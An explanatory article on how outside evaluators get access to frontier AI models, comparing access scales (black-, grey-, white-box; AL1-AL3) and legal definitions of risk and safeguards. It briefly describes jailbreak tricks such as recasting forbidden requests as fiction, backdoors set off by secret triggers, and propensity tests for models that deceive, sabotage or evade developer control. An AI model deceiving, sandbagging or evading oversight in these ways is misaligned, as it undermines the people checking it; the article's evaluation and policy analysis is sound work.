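# Shared Definitions and Standards for Evaluator Access to AI Models

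## What is evaluator access, and why does its vocabulary matter?

Evaluator access is what an AI developer lets an outside person or organization see, use and change to test one of its models. It may be only a login and a few days to type in questions. It may also include the internal numbers the model uses to compute its answers, a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, confidential documents, or conversations with the engineers. Access matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Outside tests are among the few ways for governments and the public to check a company's claims about such a model, but the company decides what access the testers get.

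Developers, evaluators and governments have never agreed on the terms they use to describe evaluator access. Someone who learns that an evaluator had "grey-box access" and found nothing alarming therefore cannot tell, from that phrase alone, what the evaluator could have found.

### Models and systems, closed and open

A model is a trained network, made up of its architecture and its weights, which are the numerical values it acquired in training. A system is the model plus what surrounds it in use, such as the chat window, the developer's standing instructions, tools for searching the web or running code, and filters that screen requests and answers. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. One model can run in many systems. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report for the London defence and security institute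 RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert note that the risks differ from one system to another.

When a chat product refuses an evaluator's request for help with a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that blocked the request before it reached the model. Someone who stole the weights would have the model without the filter, so "the model refused" and "the system refused" are separate findings. An evaluator who sees only the chat window often cannot tell which is true.

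Even the basic terms "AI model" and "AI system" have no settled definitions. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which defined a model only by its place in a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

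Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish models from the systems built on them. In a Chinese case over an application called AlienChat, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material but did not fault the underlying model's developer, because components of the system had drawn out the material. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind GPT-3.5, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restriction applied to the system, while the data may have stayed in the model. The same problem can arise in safety testing if a finding concerns the model but the remedy changes only the system.

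Whether evaluators have to ask for access depends on whether a model is open or closed. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, inspect it and train it further. Closed models are available only through a chat product or a programming interface (API), so outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show. Most disputes over evaluator access are about closed models.

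### What evaluators test

Hurel and colleagues list four kinds of assessment that outside evaluators carry out.

A dangerous capability assessment establishes the worst a model can do without safeguards. An evaluator might give the model a copy of a company network and see whether it can break in unaided. A propensity assessment examines what a model tends to do without being asked, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging a task. For example, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six staff from Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for covert misbehaviour in models, will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the training and controls meant to keep them in line.

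Safeguard testing checks how well a model's protective measures work. An evaluator might rewrite a forbidden request as a scene in a novel, or split it into harmless-looking parts, and count how often the model answers. People in the field call a successful trick a jailbreak. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model helps people do a task. One group of volunteers might plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and another with ordinary web search. The uplift is the difference between their results.

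The four need different things from the developer. An evaluator measuring the limits of a model's abilities needs a version that does not refuse requests, but the same evaluator testing safeguards needs all refusals and filters to work as they will for the public. A phrase like "full access" therefore means little unless the test is also specified.

### Black box, grey box and white box

Testers commonly describe depth of access with three terms borrowed from software testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query the system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. The paper uses these terms in a scale of access levels, AL1 to AL3.

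Each level of access lets an evaluator learn more when, for example, a model answers a question about toxins by saying it does not know. With black-box access, the evaluator sees that answer and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model wrote before it. With grey-box access, the evaluator might also see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text, and might find that the model rated the correct answer almost as likely as the one it gave. Some grey-box arrangements also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples, and a little of it may get the model to show the missing knowledge. With white-box access, the evaluator can read the weights and follow the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, to look for signs that the model is holding the answer back. The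 evaluator can also alter the internals to see what changes.

Charnock and colleagues, citing earlier work by Stephen Casper and co-authors, report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). They add that safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model is capable of, and that query limits may leave an evaluator with too few answers for sound statistics.

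The middle term, "grey-box", causes the most confusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write for people who investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong. They use the term for an investigator who has the logs, prompts, document stores and record of the system's actions but cannot see the model's internals. The typical case is a firm that has built a product on someone else's model. Charnock and colleagues use it for an evaluator who can see some of the internals but may never see a log. Each usage makes sense in its own field, but two people could both truthfully report grey-box access to the same product and have no evidence in common.

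### Who takes part

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta run extensive tests of their own, and they can see more of the model than any outsider can. Independent evaluators check those tests, try other methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. METR, for example, measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Irregular focuses on cyberattacks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom put the number of organisations in the field at a few dozen worldwide.

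Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Regulators, by contrast, hold companies to the law. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate and adversarially test them.

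Developers negotiate access from a stronger position than evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Vague terms favor the developer, which in practice decides whatever the wording leaves open.

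### How the problem came to notice

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on AI accountability. One chapter, NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), argued that the riskiest systems may need independent evaluation in addition to the developer's own. Another, NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), reported that commenters saw lack of access to AI system components as one of the chief barriers to accountability. No one had yet defined the levels of access needed. The agency saw a role for government in removing the barrier, and wrote that part of the work was "to clarify necessary levels of access and safeguards".

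Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held a virtual workshop with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence on 28 October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), many of the speakers agreed on a need for shared terminology. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, said that software researchers tend to say "security" where AI researchers say "safety". Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, said that AI security means protecting the system from the world, while AI safety means protecting the world from the system.

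The choice of word can have legal consequences. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that existing law accommodates security testing of software, and that legislators need to extend it explicitly to risks such as bias or harmful outputs. Until they do, a researcher who tests a model for discrimination may face liability that a researcher looking for software flaws would not.

Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, urged workshop participants to fix problems instead of arguing about definitions. She said that about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure development practices. Her advice works when everyone agrees that something is a flaw, but it helps less when the parties disagree about whether a test could have found the problem, as they usually do with evaluator access.

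In a November 2024 market analysis, the UK government concluded that differing frameworks and terminology between sectors and jurisdictions had fragmented AI governance and were restricting international trade in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for paying clients. Its follow-up, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), reports that assurance firms "often struggle" to get the information they need, partly because clients guard commercial secrets. Clients who do not know what an assessment requires may also fear sharing too much, or may create a security risk by handing over material that nobody needed. The roadmap covers AI products of every kind, so its evidence applies only partly to frontier models, but the mechanism it describes is general.

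The roadmap has its own scale of access, which runs from full white-box access down to relevant documents alone. The lowest level is below black-box access, where an evaluator can at least put questions to the model. The government gave a new consortium the task of mapping which information each type of assessment requires. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK, describes how the work is now divided, with the computing institute BCS in charge of professional standards.

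RUSI's report of May 2026 is narrower and more directly relevant, since it covers only closed frontier models. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from the developers, and Google supported the project. They found that developers still decide on access ad hoc and that the terms for access levels vary between jurisdictions, organisations and even individual agreements. These findings rest on the judgement of experienced participants rather than a count of contracts, so they cannot show how often the confusion does harm. Later events are consistent with them, however. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. It conceded, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for such evaluators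 existed.

### A word, a measurement and a minimum

Calls for "shared standards" tend to conflate three types of standard that standards bodies distinguish. *Types of standards*, a glossary from the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN), has separate entries for terminology standards, which cover terms and their definitions; testing standards, which cover test methods; and product standards, which specify requirements a product must fulfil. For evaluator access, the equivalents are shared terms, a shared method of measuring access, and a shared minimum requirement for access.

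Testing time is the easiest example. In a case NPR reported, SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received "4 business days (6 calendar days)". If the agreement had said only "five days", OpenAI could have counted calendar days and claimed to have met it, while SecureBio could have counted business days and claimed a shortfall. Because SecureBio named the unit and gave both counts, readers can see that it received one business day less than agreed.

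Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but SecureBio had only four. SecureBio could use the standard to report the shortfall clearly, but not to obtain more time.

Depth of access is harder, because it has no natural unit. Even if everyone agreed that "grey-box" means a partial view of the model's internals, one evaluator could use the term for a handful of log-probabilities and another for activations plus the right to fine-tune, and both would be correct. A shared measurement would have them record, in the same form, which internals they saw, in which version of the model, and over how many queries. A shared minimum would go further by setting the access required for a given conclusion. It might, for example, bar anyone from declaring a model free of a dangerous capability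 unless the evaluator was able to fine-tune it.

A minimum requirement for access can also be set before its key term is defined. The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Developers who sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". But Hurel and colleagues note that the Code does not define what access is appropriate in practice, so a developer and an evaluator can read the same commitment differently.

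Of the three, a shared definition is the easiest to agree on, because a developer gives up little by adopting one. A minimum may oblige the developer to show outsiders its most valuable secrets or to delay a launch for weeks. Hurel and colleagues put common terms first among their recommendations, though they call them "necessary but not sufficient" because the parties would also have to agree on how developers grant, secure, monitor and revoke access.

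## What does "access" consist of, and why do the scales disagree?

Access to an AI model consists of separate permissions, and an evaluator can have some without the others. For example, an evaluator may be able to retrain a model without seeing its weights, or read the developer's internal test reports without querying the model. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways to sort these permissions, and two proposals from 2026 define the same three labels, AL1 to AL3, differently.

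### Earlier proposals

The first proposals were about releasing models rather than evaluating them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle option between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer lets people use the model at arm's length, preferably through a cloud service, limits what they can do, and stops them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an article from the AI policy research centre GovAI, applies the idea to outside researchers. Its suggestions include special logins that give researchers deeper access than paying customers have, and a way for them to study how a model's behaviour changed during training.

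Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked how much access safety researchers need at a minimum. They sorted access into five categories:

- Sampling means sending the model prompts and collecting its answers. It can include seeing the probabilities behind each word and changing how the model picks among them.
- Fine-tuning may let researchers supply only examples, or also write the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training.
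- Inspecting means viewing internals such as weights, activations and gradients. Gradients indicate how each weight would have to change for the model to do better on a given example.
- Modifying means changing those internals while the model runs.
- "Meta" access covers the training data, snapshots of the model from different points in training, families of related models, and facts about how the developer built them.

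To find out which of these types of access researchers use, Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Almost every paper sampled from a model, and almost 75 per cent of the papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) also fine-tuned one. Papers that tried to explain a network's inner workings made the most use of inspecting and modifying. Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluation papers, which fits the interviewees' view that sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time. But researchers could use only the access they had, and seven interviewees, all of them academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took up.

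Missing information also caused errors. Bucknall and Trager cite a paper whose author attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback. After publication, the author learned that the developer had not trained the model that way.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box and adds two more. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model's development and use, such as code, training data and internal test results. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any procedure on the model's internals through the developer's interface, but not copy the weights.

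Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access because an evaluator who sees only outputs can find faults but rarely rule them out. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can collect many even-handed answers without knowing whether the next will be even-handed too. White-box access also lets the evaluator train a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence that the model is not adapting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

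*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what the shallowest access can do. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries produce evidence about the specific system and show how it would behave in practice. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

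### Depth, information and time

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., January 2026) covers only tests for dangerous capabilities. It separates three dimensions of access: how deeply the evaluator can get into the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluation lasts.

They take their definitions of depth from Casper and colleagues but fill them differently. Their black-box category includes much more than a login:

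- queries to the model before its release;
- checkpoints, which are saved versions from various points in training;
- a helpful-only model, which has not had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests;
- the raw chain of thought;
- a switch to turn off the input and output filters.

Casper and colleagues criticised black-box access partly because auditors could not study the filters separately from the rest of the system. This criticism is much weaker if black-box access is defined more widely to include turning the filters off, because an evaluator can then compare the answers with and without them.

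Grey-box access also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data, control sampling, and see log-probabilities, activations and the filters' responses. With white-box access, the evaluator can also change the activations, see the gradients, fine-tune with a custom loss function, and test the filters in isolation.

Information has four parts: training data, deployment configuration, internal evaluations and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. In a minimal disclosure of training data, the developer names the topics and sources it excluded and the dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) it kept. In a substantial disclosure, it adds the share of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past its filters. In a comprehensive disclosure, it gives the composition of the datasets, explains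 how it selected and cleaned them, and lets evaluators run controlled searches.

For a developer's internal evaluations, the minimum disclosure is an assertion about the results. This may be an attestation, a formal statement that the evaluator has to take on trust. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Substantial disclosure would have added the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure would have added the full reports and transcripts.

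Charnock and colleagues classify an evaluation period of one to three weeks as short. In that time, evaluators rely on existing prompts and public benchmarks, and usually cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. With twenty business days or more, they can do both. However, a longer period delays the launch, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that evaluators end up testing something unlike the version the public receives.

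### What AL1, AL2 and AL3 contain

The three access levels combine these dimensions, and each level includes everything in the level below it. In the table, "system prompt" means the developer's standing instructions to the model, and "scaffolding" means the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.

| | AL1 | Added at AL2 | Added at AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only model, chain of thought, switch for the filters | Fine-tuning on own data, sampling controls, log-probabilities, filter responses | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters; fine-tuning with a custom loss function |
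| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics, areas covered by safety training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer curated them |
| Deployment | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions | Non-public configurations for tools and data, sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
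| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design of the filters, performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, internal access rules for staff |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model and AL2 for a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

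The summary labels do not match these contents very well. AL1 is labeled "minimal information", yet it includes the design of the filters and the logic behind refusals, which the paper's own list of disclosures classes as substantial. AL2 is labeled "substantial information" but adds nothing on training data or safeguards. The paper describes AL1 as leaving too little time to design new tests and AL2 as allowing more time, although both specify 20 business days.

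Most of these mismatches arise because the categories of depth and disclosure sort items by how much they reveal, while the levels also reflect what Charnock and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice asks for and what companies have already been willing to give. Filter design is in AL1 because, on their reading of the Code, evaluators must be able to judge whether safeguards work. AL2 has no further training data because they could find no company that had disclosed more. The levels therefore describe current practice as much as they measure access, and they will change when the practice does. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this and call their levels a starting point.

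Fine-tuning is a separate problem because the paper classifies it in two ways. Its definition of white-box access, which comes from Casper and colleagues, includes the ability to fine-tune a model. But its table of methods puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and reserves white-box for fine-tuning with a custom loss function. Both choices are defensible, since fine-tuning changes the weights, which are internal to the model, but a developer can offer it through an API without revealing them, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5. Still, an evaluator who reports "white-box access, including fine-tuning" could mean fine-tuning on custom data, which any paying customer could once do, or fine-tuning with a custom loss function, which no outside evaluator of a closed model appears to have done.

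Logits raise a similar difficulty. They are the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The model turns them into probabilities, and the log-probability of token *i* is its logit minus a correction:

log *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The correction is the same for every token, so an evaluator who has the log-probabilities of all the tokens knows all the logits up to a constant, and for most purposes has the same information. Yet log-probabilities are in AL2 and full access to logits is in AL3. The number of values the evaluator gets matters more. Bucknall and Trager point out that an interface may return values for every token in the answer, for tokens the user names, or only for the few most likely candidates at each position. "Log-probabilities" in AL2 could mean any of these.

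None of the three lists includes the weights, although AL3 is the white-box level. The paper's table of methods classes viewing activations as grey-box access, but activations first appear in the lists at AL3, where the evaluator gets full access to them. A developer who lets evaluators view a few activations but not change any therefore provides access between AL2 and AL3.

### The same labels in RUSI's table

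Hurel and colleagues borrowed AL1, AL2 and AL3 for their RUSI report four months later, and recommended that the field adopt either this scale or another common one. But they attached the labels to a table of their own, with seven types of access:

- query and inference, which covers the model's outputs;
- reading the model's internals;
- writing to them;
- configuration;
- training and evaluation data;
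- environment and scaffolding;
- the computers that the model runs on.

Each type has its own entries for some or all of the three levels. Both scales place log-probabilities and ordinary fine-tuning at AL2, but they differ on much of the rest.

| Item | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt | AL1 | AL2 |
| Checkpoints, helpful-only model | AL1 | Not in the table |
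| Logits | AL3 | AL2 |
| Read-only view of some activations | Between AL2 and AL3 | AL2 |
| Weights | Not in the levels | AL3 |
| Training data | Breakdown of the datasets at AL3 | Full data at AL3 |
| Hardware and network specifications | Not in the levels | AL3 |
| Time | 20 business days or more | Not in the table |

Suppose a developer and an evaluator sign a contract for "AL1 access" to a new model, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model can help someone make a toxin. Under the scale by Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator gets a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, the system prompt and a month to work. The evaluator can then probably tell whether the model gives a poor answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it is refusing. Under RUSI's table, the developer can meet the contract with final answers, refusals, the name of the model and some basic documentation,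 which makes it much harder for the evaluator to tell why an answer is poor.

The stakes for the developer are higher at AL3. Under RUSI's table, an AL3 evaluator can read the weights and the whole training set, while under the other scale the evaluator works with activations and gradients and receives a description of the data. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights, which narrows the gap. But a developer that agreed to AL3 under the other scale would still be alarmed to receive a request based on RUSI's table.

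The difference in purpose probably explains most of this. Charnock and colleagues start from what an evaluator can find out, and to an evaluator the raw chain of thought is just more output. Hurel and colleagues start from what someone could steal or misuse. They group the chain of thought with other outputs that a competitor could collect in bulk to train a copy, so they reasonably put it a level higher. Their interest in security also explains the rows on hardware and login credentials, which an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would seldom ask for. Neither placement is a mistake, but the two scales use the same labels for different questions.

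RUSI's own use of the labels also varies. The report's matrix, which rates the risk of each type of access, stops at AL2 for configuration and for environment and scaffolding, but the list of access types takes both up to AL3. The executive summary counts six types of access, the text counts seven, and the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. These slips are small, and the report describes itself as a living contribution, but they suggest that even careful users find it hard to apply the labels consistently.

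### Why a single ladder fails

A single ladder of levels can't rank every access arrangement, because one arrangement can give more of one kind of access and less of another. For example, suppose one evaluator has log-probabilities for five days, and another has ordinary queries, full internal test reports and six weeks. The first sees more detailed model outputs but has less time and documentation.

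Such cases are common. Three depths of access and three degrees of disclosure for each of four kinds of information give 243 possible combinations, even without counting time. Charnock and colleagues name three of them. They acknowledge that developers need not offer the same level on every dimension, and invite people to treat the taxonomy as a menu. This is sensible, but an evaluator who does so can no longer report the resulting access as a single level.

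Each level includes everything in the level below, so a shortfall in one item can also leave an arrangement below the lowest level. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AL1 requires at least 20 business days, so on a strict reading none of them reached it, and they would not have reached it even with the model weights.

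In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divide access into three elements: the part of the model or its documentation that someone can reach, what that person may do with it, and which group the person belongs to. They write that the popular idea of a "spectrum of access" has been useful, but could suggest that what people can do with a model grows in proportion to their access, and that this holds across different fields. Neither is necessarily true, since log-probabilities may help greatly in scoring a multiple-choice test on virology but be of little use for finding a hidden backdoor.

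#### Reading and writing

Reading a model's internals and changing them are separate permissions, and neither includes the other. Bucknall and Trager give the example of ablation, in which a researcher sets part of a network to zero and observes how the network's behaviour changes. The researcher can learn what that part does without seeing its original values. Someone with read-only access can look for signs of concealed knowledge but cannot test whether removing what they find changes the model's answers.

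One advantage of RUSI's table is that it keeps reading and writing in separate rows. In the scale by Charnock and colleagues, AL3 combines them as the ability to view and change the model's internal states. A developer might well want to grant read access without write access, since someone who can write to a model can plant a fault in it.

Casper and colleagues treat permission to copy a model's weights separately from permission to analyze them. An evaluator with de facto white-box access can run the same analyses as someone holding the weights, but cannot take the weights away. RUSI's table does not indicate whether "full access to model weights" includes permission to keep a copy.

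Permissions that are listed separately can also overlap in practice. Kembery and colleagues note that a user may be able to work out facts about one component by querying another. For example, researchers have used log-probabilities to infer the size and architecture of a commercial model. A developer can therefore reveal some details of a model's architecture without granting access to them.

#### What more time or more documents cannot replace

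Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot offer more time could partly make up for it with deeper access or more information. They also say that the dimensions of access do not appear to be substitutable. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be right, depending on what limits the evaluator.

Deeper access can save time when the obstacle is statistical. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2 per cent of the time, an evaluator who collects 100 responses has about a 13 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.98 to the power of 100). With access to log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the probability of a particular dangerous answer directly from the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

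In other cases the evaluator lacks the right kind of evidence. No number of ordinary prompts will trigger a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Charnock and colleagues judge that such a flaw would remain very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator had the full dataset and the developer's specification for the model. Extra documents can also go unread, since an evaluator with four days will hardly get through a large archive of internal transcripts. Most deeper methods take longer than simple prompting.

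Little is known about how often each situation arises. In 2024 Kembery and colleagues found that existing research on access had too little data on what each kind of access makes possible, used inadequate concepts, and dealt mostly with public access. They proposed that organisations run evaluations under different kinds of access and record how the results change. Charnock and colleagues assigned items to their levels based on published work and discussions with experts, so the order of the levels is an informed judgement. Comparisons like those Kembery and colleagues proposed would be needed to show that evaluators reliably find more at AL2 than at AL1.

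### Delivery, timing and the developer's own staff

Neither scale includes the means of delivery in its levels, although both papers discuss it. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to deliver deep access. A developer can build a research API that runs white-box procedures on its own servers. It can give evaluators a mock version of the model and data to write their tests on, then run those tests on the real model. Or it can bring evaluators into a secure room at its offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

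The method of delivery affects both what the evaluator can do and how safe the arrangement is. Through an API, an evaluator can run only the procedures that the developer thought to support. Someone on site can work more flexibly and follow up an unexpected result, but has to travel and work under the developer's observation. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that hide each party's material from the other, avoid some of these problems. But Charnock and colleagues report that they still require every party to be online at the same time and must become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably. Three evaluators who each had "white-box access to activations" through a different one of these routes could run quite different tests.

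The levels also don't cover the stage of development. AL1 includes checkpoints but doesn't specify how many, or from which points in training. An evaluator who gets a single checkpoint one week before launch can test roughly what the public will receive, while one with a series of checkpoints can see when a dangerous ability first appeared, and perhaps which phase of training produced it. Evaluators also need to know that the model will stay the same while they work. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers keep older versions available after releasing newer ones, so that researchers can finish and repeat their studies. The levels don't cover the right to publish either, so two evaluators at AL3 may differ in whether they can share their findings.

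These scales all measure access by what the evaluator receives. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on an online forum, instead proposes measuring the gap between what a developer's employees can use and what outside researchers can use. This gap can widen even when an evaluator's level on the other scales rises. It also widens if the developer's staff start using a far more capable internal model while the evaluator keeps the same access to last year's model.

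## What do "risk" and "safeguard" mean in an evaluation?

Readers can misunderstand an evaluation's result even when the evaluator had deep access and plenty of time, because people use "risk" and "safeguard" as loosely as "access". Some definitions of risk concern how likely a harm is, and others mainly concern how large it would be. The thresholds developers announce when they release a model concern what the model can do. A "safeguard" may be a model's trained refusal to answer, a filter, a check on the customer, or the encryption on a file.

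Official glossaries are of little help in defining "risk" and "safeguard". NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), part of the agency's report on AI accountability, describes the process of defining AI policy terms as "ongoing and fluid". It uses "risks" to explain accountability but has no entry for "risk" or "safeguard". The EU and US governments drew up a joint list of terms partly to bring their risk-based approaches closer together. The second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, added 13 terms and amended 24, but neither "risk" nor "safeguard" is among them.

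### Definitions in law and in standards

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The EU's AI Act defines risk this way in *Article 3*, as does ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who draft safety standards. *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), a draft European standard meant to support the AI Act, takes its definition from Guide 51. The draft went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 and is not yet in force.

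The draft also borrows Guide 51's account of how harm occurs. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and people exposed to a hazard are in a hazardous situation. For example, if a model can write working attack software, that ability is a hazard. A hospital with a vulnerable network is in a hazardous situation, and the harm occurs if a patient is injured when the hospital's systems fail. The probability of harm covers the whole sequence, including the chance that staff notice in time to limit the damage.

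People who share this definition of risk can still disagree about what counts as harm. Guide 51 counts damage to property and the environment. The European draft counts such damage only when it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, and it treats interference with those rights as a harm in itself. A cyberattack whose only effect was to wreck a company's servers would be a harm under Guide 51 but might not be under the draft.

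ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect may be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment. A developer could list a delayed launch, a lawsuit or a sudden rush of customers as risks. Harm to a stranger counts only if it affects one of the developer's objectives, which may include public safety. The European draft, by contrast, excludes risks faced by organisations from its scope.

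The AI Act has a separate term, "systemic risk", for general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so a model can be classified as having systemic risk before anyone has estimated how likely it is to cause harm.

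California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" mainly by the size of the harm. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
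- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original text used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people. The amended text follows California's definition, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people.

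Neither state's law attaches a probability to these figures. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude fanciful scenarios, but assessors could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material. The single-incident condition also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model contributed to 1,000 attacks that each did $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

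### What capability thresholds measure

Developers usually set their own thresholds by capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

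Both conditions begin with the words "The model can", and neither includes how many people might misuse the model, how often they would succeed or who would suffer. The same is true of the level below, "High", which covers models that remove existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks at scale. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also describe abilities. CB-1 is about significantly helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 is about helping more expert groups make new and potentially far more destructive ones.

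OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The evidence came from tests of skill, including ExploitBench, a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws, on which Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The published scores reflect the wider access that OpenAI offers for defensive work, not the default product.

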